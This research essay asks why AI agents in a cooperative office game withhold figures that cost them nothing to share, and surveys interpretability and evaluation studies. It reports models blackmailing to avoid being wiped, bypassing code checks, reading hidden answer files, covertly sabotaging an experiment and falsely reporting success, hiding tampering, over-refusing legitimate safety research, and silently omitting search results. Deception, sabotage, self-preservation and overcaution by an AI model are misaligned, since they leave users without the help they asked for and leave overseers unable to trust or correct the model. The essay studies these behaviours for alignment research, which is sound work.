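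Even the chain of thought may come after the decision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. On questions that mostly required recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start, well before a second model reading the reasoning could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its internal activity and from its written reasoning at about the same pace. Whether to send a colleague one figure is an easy question, so deliberation about it might have had no effect on the decision, even if it looks honest.

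Stated plans are more dependable than stated motives. Wang's poker players almost always made the move they had announced, but their announcements often did not follow from their reasoning. In a further test, Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the cost of staying in relative to the pot, a rule for comparing them, and then its decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, Haiku's decision broke the rule it had just written. Of these 218 decisions, 99.5% were too cautious, which suggests a habit of hedging more than an inability to compare two numbers. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8% of the total.

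An o3 agent might go wrong in the same way. It could correctly state that the goal is group revenue, then decide on a trade that delays everybody and carry it out. Yadav and colleagues could have checked whether agents that wrote about leverage in their notes later ignored more requests than other copies of the same model. They publish rates only by model, so their results don't show whether the notes predict behaviour within the game.

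### What a single sentence changes

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested reasons that models had written themselves, rather than reasons planted by an experimenter. They gave four reasoning models a scenario in which an AI system at a fictional company learns from the company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning may include a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like an admission of their motive.

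To find out what such a sentence does, the researchers cut the reasoning just before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations replace the sentence with one that has a different meaning. A model often returns to the same idea later, so they repeated the procedure until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the outcomes without the idea and the outcomes with it:

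importance = Σ *p*(*i*) × ln[*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)]

Here *p*(*i*) is the probability of outcome *i* (such as blackmail, a polite appeal or acceptance) when the sentence's idea is absent, and *q*(*i*) is its probability when the sentence is present. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the sentence doesn't change these probabilities.

The measured effect of sentences about self-preservation was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an effect of 0.002 would shift the probability of one of them from 50% to about 53%. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect, so they were a better guide to the cause of the blackmail than the apparent confession of a self-preservation motive.

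However, the method measures the effect of writing a sentence, which may differ from the effect of having the motive. A model with a strong tendency to protect itself might do so whether or not it wrote about that tendency. Macar and colleagues therefore call their result, which comes from a single scenario, suggestive rather than definitive.

They also studied influences that a model never mentions. They collected cases where a smaller DeepSeek model saw a hint and adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often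 when the model had seen a hint. A competitive tendency could work this way too, for instance by affecting which messages an agent attends to first. The agent's notes would then contain no decision to withhold help.

Researchers could apply this method directly to the sharing experiment with DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is open to inspection. With o3, they could at least delete a plan to bargain from an agent's note history and rerun the next round. The wording of any replacement would matter. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage the threat had little effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model generated had much more. Hao and colleagues' handwritten reasons did have large effects, perhaps because they were flat orders placed at the start of the reasoning.

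When revenues were hidden and their old notes were also removed, o3's teams made a small and uncertain gain, which is little evidence that the notes kept the bargaining going. o3 may have come up with the same idea anew in each round.

### When reasoning is worth reading

The hints in most of these experiments are so simple that a model can use them without writing out its reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Anthropic's study raises this objection and argues that written reasoning should be much more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it.

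METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that they could not solve, and clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, and others required a calculation or a puzzle. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue, METR found only three in which the model may have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue. Models often did not say that they were using a clue, but their written reasoning showed it. An automatic detector that saw only the problem, the reasoning and the answer caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may also have made them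 more open about using them.

An agent can ignore a request without reasoning about it, so its writing may show no trace of the neglect. But to bargain over several rounds, an agent has to remember who has offered what and which figures it means to hold back. Agents can see their old notes but not their old chain of thought, so the notes are a natural place to keep a plan. By METR's argument, o3's remarks about leverage are therefore more credible as descriptions of what it was doing than as explanations of why. Such remarks are nearly absent from about 1,000 of o3-mini's notes, which is evidence against a long-running scheme to withhold help but not against simple neglect or overload.

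Notes can also suggest what to test. Without o3's remark about the value of 100, few people would think to test whether removing those numbers from the prompt stops the bargaining. *Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody has access to the true reason for a model's action. The evidence for deliberate bargaining comes closest to that standard in o3, whose notes fit both its poor score with automatic requests and its large gain when sending earned a payment. GPT-5-mini also wrote about trades, but its output doubled when the prompt spelled out what to do, so it may have only been guessing that the task required bargaining.

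## Which tests can show why a model held back?

o3's notes suggest why it might have withheld figures, and an experimenter can test those suggestions by changing the game. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used this approach on four cases of worrying or surprising behaviour by language models. They have called it both model incrimination and model forensics.

The investigator first reads many runs, including the model's reasoning, to see how the model understood its situation and to collect possible explanations. The investigator then changes the prompt or the environment so that the explanations predict different behaviour. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because the investigator uses it only to form hypotheses.

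*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a bad action as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intent. Suppose agent 5 was holding out for a trade. It made a mistake if it thought the game called for bargaining, but it was misaligned if it knew that bargaining would lower the group's revenue. An indifferent agent that understood the instruction and ignored it would also count as misaligned, so misalignment does not require hostility.

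### Tedious fixes

Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts in a coding task show how the method works. Kimi had to install a program that would check a software library before every commit (saved change) for places where the code confused one kind of data with another, such as text and numbers. The library already had such errors, so the program blocked Kimi's own commit until Kimi either fixed them all, which was tedious, or found a way around them, as it did in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

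The investigators tested two explanations for Kimi's shortcuts. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so when asked in the third person. It never did, which rules out ignorance of what the task required. The drop in shortcuts by itself could also mean that Kimi found a long list of fixes too difficult, but its remarks were about the amount of work.

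The third-person answers show that Kimi could tell what the user wanted, but it may not have had this in mind when it took the shortcut. In another of Singh and colleagues' cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number, with hints that were often wrong. The hint program's code showed which file held the number, and in 76.8% of runs Kimi read the number from that file. When the researchers asked it right afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes 16 times out of 20, but it never said yes when it judged such a run from the outside. Singh and colleagues suspect that it had talked itself into cheating during the run.

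A copy of o3 might likewise advise agent 5 to send the figure, even though o3 withheld it during a game. That advice would show only that o3 can understand the rules. For a fair comparison, the adviser should also see agent 5's whole prompt, including old messages, because a short summary would remove the clutter that may have caused the failure.

To find out whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove, the investigators let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose the narrow review more often after using one than after honest work, but Kimi did not. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. Kimi might still have known that the developer would disapprove but suspected a test,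 misunderstood the choice, or been willing to use a workaround but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination* therefore describes the result as an absence of evidence, with limited confidence.

Models sometimes conceal what they have done. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the job had finished normally. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. This is much better evidence of a model knowingly defying a user than anything in the sharing experiment, where agents offered trades openly, often on a public channel.

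### The funding email

Unlike Kimi's shortcuts, which had one main cause, the funding-email case had several causes, and some hid others. Kimi K2.5, a later model, was asked to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the files showed that the company's main client used its product to surveil ethnic minorities. Kimi could improve the email as asked, refuse, or tell the investors about the surveillance. It told them in 65% of runs.

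Singh and colleagues changed the files and the prompt to see which details mattered:

| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced by routine content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed (the product monitors vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| No mention that the work runs without supervision | 51% |
| Investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Legal assessment says the business is lawful | 56% |
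| Company based in Sweden | 59% |
| Several of the main causes removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single change. The company's country also had an effect, but stronger causes concealed it at first. Moving the company to Sweden produced a fall of only six points, which is within the margin of error.

The researchers found this in a version from which they had already removed several causes, leaving a disclosure rate of 18%. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate only to 13%. With the company still in Myanmar, removing a sentence about how vaguely it had described its client to investors left the rate at 19%. Making both changes brought it down to 3%. Either detail alone was apparently enough to keep most of the remaining disclosures going, so removing one at a time made both look unimportant. (The low starting rate doesn't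 explain the difference. Moving the company to Sweden cut the odds of disclosure by a factor of about 1.3 in the original scenario and 7.6 in the stripped-down one.)

The same thing could have happened when Yadav and colleagues hid the Revenue Board. If o3 bargained both because it saw a ranking and because it mistook the figures' values for prices, the mistake alone would still have given it enough reason to bargain after the ranking was hidden. The small gain from hiding the board is therefore weak evidence against rivalry as a cause.

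Testing every combination of the four suspect features (the ranking, the values, the word "transfer" and the agents' old notes) would settle why a model held back. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and five runs of each would take 80 runs per model. Replaying one saved moment, such as agent 5's turn in round 12, would take much less computing, because an experimenter could generate that turn 100 times under each combination without running the rest of the game.

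Singh and colleagues also varied the email's recipient. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a prospective buyer, but in only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a licensing regulator and 11% to landlords. If Kimi had objected only to the surveillance itself, the rates should have been more even. It seems to have been trying mainly to warn people who could lose money by not knowing. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

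The existing records of the sharing experiment might allow a similar comparison. An agent that wants to finish first should be least willing to help colleagues who are close to it or ahead of it in the ranking. An agent that misunderstands transfers, or gives no weight to helping, has no reason to treat colleagues differently by rank. Yadav and colleagues don't report response rates by the rank of the agent asking.

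### When a changed prompt misleads

Experimenters can rarely change just one thing about a test. When Singh and colleagues presented the secret-number test as a casual guessing game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made Kimi more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The seriousness of the test may therefore have mattered more than the 20-point fall suggests.

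A change can also fail to alter the belief it targets. In the mathematics test where DeepSeek R1 underperformed, adding a sentence that asked for its best work left much of the underperformance in place, because R1 reasoned its way around the request. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend rereading the reasoning after every change. Outsiders can't do this properly for closed models like o3.

Chance can also look like an effect. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports tests in which seven open-weight models filled in records, such as tax returns and insurance claims, and sometimes falsified them. In 14 of the comparisons, the model turned out to have seen identical text in both conditions. The rate of falsification still rose in seven of these and fell in five, although no difference was statistically significant. The sharing experiment had only five runs per version, so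 a few of its smaller changes could easily be noise of this kind.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked on a model that had the motive. That requires a positive control, meaning a model with a known motive on which the test gives the expected result.

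### Do models notice the test?

Models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test, and they may then behave differently. The effect has been modest where researchers have measured it. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in under 10% of the funding-email runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected an evaluation in 12 of the 20 runs in the simulated laboratory. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but this difference is far too small to be meaningful with so few runs. However, Lynch and colleagues point out that the model that suspected a test most often also sabotaged in secret most often.

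Counting such remarks misses models that suspect a test but don't say so. A more direct method is to tell the model it is being tested. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, adding one sentence saying that the task was part of an evaluation lowered the average rate of falsified records from 32.4% to 25.4%, so most of the falsification continued.

Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that works out what a test is measuring from one that only notices that its surroundings are artificial. For tests of costless help, the second is the more serious worry. The sharing experiment, with its invented company and figures called "Q50", looks very much like a game, and many games reward bargaining. An agent could withhold figures because it thinks it is supposed to play a negotiation game. The test itself would have caused this misreading, which might disappear in a real office. *If we had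 a misalignment warning shot* mentions that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions rarely stopped it, but most of the cheating disappeared when its opponent was a human. Putting a person in agent 4's place would be a similar check.

### Do models have motives?

Asking why a model acted assumes that it has something like a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Jack Lindsey of Anthropic with the objection that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another, or that one part of its network may drive an action while another part registers disapproval. Kimi's two verdicts on its own cheating fit this description at least as well as they fit self-deception. There may be no single answer to whether such a model "knew".

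The essay responds by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. Calling o3 competitive then means predicting that it withholds more whenever somebody else can overtake it, in this game and in others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar standard automatically. Its software finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompts to investigate the cause, and judges an explanation by how well it predicts the model's response to further edits.

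Not all behaviour meets this standard. In one test, a model found a note whose writer admitted to making an evaluation too easy, so that nobody could use the results to develop weapons. The model then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from a human developer. R1 showed the same pattern when the note gave other reasons for the tampering, so "R1 stays consistent with its earlier self" is a useful summary. DeepSeek V3.2 trusted different sources depending on the reason, and Singh and colleagues had little confidence that they could predict its response to a new combination of source and reason.

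R1's tendency may matter in the sharing experiment, where agents reread their own notes. An agent that planned to bargain in round 3 might keep bargaining to stay consistent. R1's teams finished 26% more tasks when Yadav and colleagues hid the notes, but that change also hid the ranking.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the wider body of research that describes AI failures in terms of human traits such as deception or self-preservation. They accept such terms but want researchers to define them concretely and match their claims to their evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions that rule out other explanations. They say that readers often mistake behavioural evidence for causal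 evidence, and that many studies lack the controls that would expose a simpler cause, such as confusion about priorities, which turned out to be the cause in the shutdown case.

They also tested how reliable the measurements were. When they scored the same set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the rate of "misaligned" answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then examined deception probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes often wrongly flagged deception when a model was openly sarcastic or reciting a line it had been given.

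By these standards, the response rates in the sharing experiment are behavioural evidence, and the automation results are causal evidence about which side of the exchange failed. Yadav and colleagues also write that some models were "*sabotaging* other agents". That is a claim about motive, but for most of the models their interventions don't rule out misreading or overload.

Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, since industries such as tobacco used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They answer that people can act on weak evidence as long as they don't describe it as strong. A company whose agents don't share information can add a clear protocol without knowing why they held back, but it needs to know the cause to predict what the same agents will do under different rules.

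### Predictions for costless help

The table shows what each explanation predicts for agents like agent 5. "Rise" means agents answer more requests. The last column indicates whether Yadav and colleagues ran the test.

| Test | Learned caution | Competition prior | Misreading | Indifference | Random error | Run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Right answers | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers | Mostly right answers | No |
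| Third-person advice | Often "hold back" | "Send it" | "Hold back" or "trade" | "Send it" | Nearly always "send it" | No |
| Clearer instruction about the rules | Rise only if it says that sharing is safe | Little change | Large rise | Little change | Little change | Partly |
| No rivals or ranking | No change | Rise | Rise only if the ranking misled the agent | No change | No change | Partly |
| Scripted, generous partners | Rise if false figures had caused the caution | Few answers at first, then a rise | No change | No change | No change | Partly |
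| Shorter output needed to send | No change | No change | No change | Rise | Rise if the errors are slips in writing | No |
| Checkpoints before and after reinforcement training | Withholding starts with safety training | More withholding afterwards | Could go either way | No clear prediction | Probably fewer failures afterwards | No |
| Internal measurements | Suppressing refusal signals causes a rise | Signs of rivalry precede withholding | Sending registers as a loss | Request registers but has little effect | Signals vary between runs | No |

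These predictions are rough. A competitive model might also recommend bargaining to others, and a model could misread something the comprehension questions don't cover, so the pattern across several rows is more informative than any single result. An agent that answers the comprehension questions correctly, advises sending, and sends more when sending takes only one short word is probably indifferent or prone to slips. Slips should leave traces, such as commands with a misspelt identifier, and should vary when the experimenter repeats the same turn.

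Yadav and colleagues ran three of the tests in part. Their protocol gave agents a clearer instruction by ordering them to send figures, but it didn't correct any belief about the rules. They hid the ranking, but hid other things at the same time. They had software play one side of the exchange, but never tested an agent with scripted colleagues who both asked and gave generously. That test would be especially useful for o3. If o3 withholds because of a competition prior, its withholding should fade over the rounds, since such a prior by definition weakens once others have shown that they are not rivals. Withholding caused by a misreading of the word "transfer" should last.

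Some of the untried tests would take little effort. Comprehension questions and requests for third-person advice need only a saved prompt and a few hundred replies. To shorten the output, a test could let an agent send a figure by typing the request's number instead of the colleague's identifier and the figure's exact name and value. This corresponds to giving Kimi fewer errors to fix.

Checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, are harder to get. OpenAI has not published any for o3, but some open models have them. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* used OLMo 2's public checkpoints to compare the model before and after training on preferred and rejected answers, and found that a harmful behaviour had emerged during that stage. The same comparison before and after reinforcement training could test whether withholding emerges there, provided both versions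 play well enough to finish some tasks.

Research on refusals provides a good precedent for internal measurements. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Gupta and colleagues, found a pattern of internal activity behind refusals in several open-weight models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept nearly all their general abilities. If removing that pattern also made DeepSeek-R1's agents answer more requests, learned caution would be a likely cause of their withholding. A probe for rivalry would be less reliable because it might respond to any mention of trading, much as the deception probes responded to sarcasm.

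An agent that regularly overlooks requests while busy with its own tasks fits none of the five columns well, since it understands the rules and its failures are not random. Reminding it of the requests would test for this. In another case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve a weaker model's general skill at mathematics, but it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggested poor judgement rather than an intention to cheat. Agents in the sharing experiment could list their unanswered requests at the start of every turn. If that alone led them to send the figures, they had probably been overlooking the requests.

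The tests also need checking. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building pairs of models that behave identically for different reasons, then seeing whether an investigator can tell them apart. Here, researchers could give one team of models secret instructions to bargain for advantage, and another a prompt that falsely says senders lose their copy. Both teams should withhold figures. If investigators couldn't tell the teams apart using comprehension questions and third-person advice, those tests would not help explain why o3 withholds help.

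## Is learned caution the explanation?

Learned caution has a better-documented origin than the other explanations because developers deliberately train models to hold back. It is much less clear whether that training could make an agent ignore a colleague's request for a sales figure.

### How training produces caution

Developers show a model examples of an assistant declining dangerous requests, then use reinforcement learning to reward similar refusals. The model has to guess which requests are dangerous, because a request rarely reveals who wrote it or why. Suppose it thinks a request is harmful with probability *h*, and that training penalises helping with a harmful request by *H* and refusing a harmless one by *R*. Refusing then has the lower expected penalty when

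*h* × *H* > (1 − *h*) × *R*, which means *h* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

If training penalises harmful help nine times as heavily as needless refusal, the model does best to refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If training never penalises needless refusals, *R* is zero and the model does best to refuse whenever there is any chance of harm. Models don't literally calculate this, but the formula separates two sources of needless refusals: a threshold that is too low, which is a disposition, and an estimate of *h* that is too high, which is a mistaken belief about the request.

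The estimate goes wrong when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen program shares a verb with questions about killing people. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a less obvious resemblance. Researchers tracked a feature (a pattern of internal activity linked to a concept) that represented fraud or deception. It often became active when users asked the model to play a human character, even to help them practise for a call centre job.

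Agents also learn caution about what they read. A web page, file or message can contain a prompt injection, so developers plant hostile instructions in training tasks and reward the model for not following them. Anthropic writes that much of this training currently aims for the model not to mention suspected injections. That makes it a better candidate than ordinary refusal training for explaining agent 5's silence.

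### How often models refuse harmless requests

Refusal rates depend heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. GPT-5 mini refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts designed to look dangerous. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports very low rates of over-refusal on a broader range of prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. These findings are compatible because few ordinary requests look dangerous.

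Developers have tried to reduce over-refusal in different ways. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved towards what it calls safe completions, having previously trained models to either comply or refuse. The new training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, so a model can explain a risky subject in general terms without giving operational details. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that unhelpfulness has real downsides and isn't automatically safe. In the formula, that raises *R*.

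Partial answers make caution harder to measure. A model that replies vaguely has not refused, but it may have withheld most of what the user needed, as the 14 models did with the marketing student's question and others like it. Refusal rates could therefore fall while some of the caution continues in the form of vague answers.

### A preference for doing nothing

Caution might also extend beyond a reaction to danger. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful action. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, distinguishes this bias from status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

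The example of the roommate and the important call comes from University College London research that measured this bias in several models. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked the models to predict or advise on people's decisions in realistic dilemmas. Their first study compared the models' answers on 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good. Others set the costs and benefits of an action against a moral rule, and on these the models usually favoured inaction, more strongly than the participants did.

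As the roommate example showed, a preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a habit of saying "no". Asking both "Should I do it?" and "Should I refrain?" separates the two tendencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recommends inaction 80% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. Its average is 70%, which is 20 points above an even split, and the habit of saying "no" moves the result by 10 points in either direction. (An even split is the right baseline only if the dilemmas are balanced, which is one reason to compare models with people.)

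In a second study by Cheung and colleagues, the models again favoured inaction more than people did, and all of them except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not. Both biases also appeared in dilemmas closer to everyday life, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes the biases. That supports the learned disposition explanation, but it doesn't show whether refusal training or some other part of fine-tuning is responsible.

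These dilemmas are very different from agent 5's situation, because acting in them breaks a rule or hurts somebody, and sending a figure does neither. Omission bias might make ignoring a colleague seem more excusable, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer doing so. The models were also more altruistic than people on the dilemmas about self-interest, which are closer to the sharing experiment. A general reluctance to act also doesn't fit o3's behavior well, since its teams exchanged about 1,000 requests and figures per run.

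### Refusing to help with safety research

The closest real case of models withholding help out of caution, when they could give it at no loss to themselves, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 each work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Another model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's commands.

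The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing self-preservation in a model or improving its mathematics;
- the work involved, such as writing training data or summarising experiments;
- whether the assistant would be working on itself or on a different model;
- whether it worked alone or with a user.

They found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less.

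Self-preservation doesn't seem to explain the refusals, although the models sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid and worth keeping. Overall, they refused about as often when the research concerned a different model. This test isn't perfect, because an assistant might expect the other model to replace it, but refusals should still have dropped somewhat if self-preservation were the cause. The purpose of the research mattered most, and the models refused far more often when it was related to safety than when it was an ordinary goal such as better mathematics.

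The models' other stated reasons sound like caution. They objected to helping train themselves without human oversight, or said a task was too broad for an AI to carry out without approval. Sometimes they recommended changes but would not make them.

The researchers' simulation setup caused some of the refusals. They had told the model playing the users to look for misalignment, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For example, it turned a project to improve mathematics into one to make models solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Removing the instruction reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals on ordinary research but slightly increased Opus 4.5's.

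When the models worked alone, they had to run a command to report that they had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often ran it without attempting the task. The software then sent reminders, and after two or three, the models occasionally reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it. Their refusals therefore seem to have rested partly on a judgement they could revise, though repeated reminders may also have pressured them into complying.

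Souly and colleagues encountered the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the scenarios because doing so would assist research involving deception. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 complied after a researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work was important, but Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

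### What the models took the requests for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 attributes the refusals to models giving too much weight to language common in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. People who write jailbreaks often justify a request before anyone has questioned it, or explain at length why it is legitimate. Anthropic reproduced the refusals with reasonable requests for help with safety research, each including some background about the user and the project. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of these requests and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Small changes in wording often avoided a refusal.

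This might explain why the file of questions and answers worked on one model but not the other. A justification can correct a mistaken belief about a request, but it can also make the request look more like a jailbreak. Two refusals are too few to test the idea.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Opus 4.6 for software that would make test prompts look like real use to the model being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, saying the software would undermine safety tests, although the software was meant to make them more realistic. This explanation made so little sense that Anthropic's researchers suspected the model was hiding its real reason, so they examined its internal activity.

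Features linked to harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was reading the prompt. The researchers found no additional signs of concealment where the model gave its odd justification. They concluded that Opus 4.6 refused because it actually perceived the request as harmful.

This is better evidence than the stated reason alone, but it is still a correlation. Anthropic reports reading these features but not suppressing them to see whether the model would then help. It also studied Opus 4.6, which had already been trained to make fewer such refusals, so the explanation may not cover every refusal by the 4.5 models. Some of their refusals in AISI's simulation were objections to the aim of the research, and rewording the request would not remove those objections.

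In Anthropic's example, the refusal came from both a learned disposition to refuse requests Opus 4.6 judged harmful and a wrong belief about what the user wanted. A better estimate of harm would have prevented this refusal, and a higher threshold for refusing might have too.

Later models have mostly stopped refusing such work. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported near-zero refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview across 297 scenarios. When asked, these models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so they might behave differently in practice. Still, a behaviour common in late 2025 had almost disappeared from the same kind of test within about half a year, so training can evidently remove it.

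### Search results that a model left out

Agent 5 said nothing, so open refusals are an imperfect parallel. A closer one is the case where an early version of Opus 4.5 left false search results out of its answer.

An automated tester asked the model what it would most like to look up. The model chose research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and ran a search. The tester, which also wrote the search results, returned invented news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model had been told that the user would not see these results. It replied that the field was making interesting progress and summarized it from what it already knew, without mentioning the reports.

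Anthropic traced the omission to training against prompt injections. A feature linked to such injections was active on the search results. Before the model replied, a feature linked to ignoring them became active, as did one for "holding back one's true thoughts". The researchers checked a random sample of transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning and found the same pattern in some of them. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters without mentioning it.

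The model was right to doubt the reports, since they were false, but it should not have left them out without comment or presented what it already knew as if the search had found it. It also seems to have partly understood the problem. When Anthropic had the model write 30 analyses of the conversation from an outsider's point of view, it approved of the reply in most of them, but in 12 it mentioned that the reply could look uncooperative or deceptive.

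The habit of ignoring suspicious material would be more harmful if the material were genuine. A colleague's message asking for company data resembles a prompt injection in some ways, because it comes from another agent and requests information. An agent trained to ignore injections could leave such a message unanswered, even if it were sent three times.

### Does caution fit the sharing experiment?

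If caution explains the missing figures, agents should withhold more when they see a sign of risk or a reason for distrust. The prompt contains one such cue, a notice that agents can alter values and so halve a task's revenue. Yadav and colleagues report no version of the game that removed or changed this notice, so its effect is unknown.

The notice is an odd reason to withhold figures, because only the recipient of a false figure loses revenue. Caution should make an agent hesitate to use the figures it receives, but it doesn't explain a reluctance to share its own. o3's submission rates partly fit that pattern. Its agents were slow to submit tasks in the ordinary game, where colleagues could send false figures, but submitted everything when software supplied true ones. The bonus, which rewarded only truthful sending, also raised their submission rate. But the protocol raised it almost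 as much, to 73.3%, without any assurance that figures were true, so greater trust isn't needed to explain the improvement.

The notice is also in the prompt from the first round. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini still answered every request in the 10-round game, so the notice alone is not enough to stop agents from sharing. Distrust could still build up during a longer game as false figures circulate and agents warn one another. In the round 12 snapshot, agent 4 writes that a figure from agent 1 "seems degraded" and that agent 7 "seems trustworthy". But agent 4 had asked even agent 7 for something in exchange, which looks more like bargaining than fear.

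Suspicion of prompt injection doesn't explain o3's behaviour well either. An agent that thought a request was an attack would have no reason to call its figure a bargaining chip. When software sent all the requests, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 93.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.9%, so the format did not stop every model from answering. This explanation is more plausible for requests that an agent ignored without comment, but the published results don't include a count of these.

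The agents' notes offer little evidence about learned caution, because Yadav and colleagues did not search them for words about risk, suspicion or safety. The nearest category is conditional language, such as waiting for a reply before sending. The share of notes with only conditional language, calculated by subtracting the rate of hard defection from the rate for all four categories, is 8.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best cooperator, and 4.6% for o3. Conditional language therefore doesn't track withholding across models, though it is a poor measure of caution. No agent turns down a request as unsafe in the notes or messages that the researchers print.

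The game records may already allow a better test. Some figures, such as a department's budget or an analysis of customers, sound more confidential than others, such as regional market data. Each task draws its figures at random, so chance determines which kind a colleague needs. If agents were protecting confidential information, they should have answered fewer requests for budgets than for market data. An agent that wanted to trade would have no obvious reason to make that distinction. Yadav and colleagues don't break down their response rates by type of figure.

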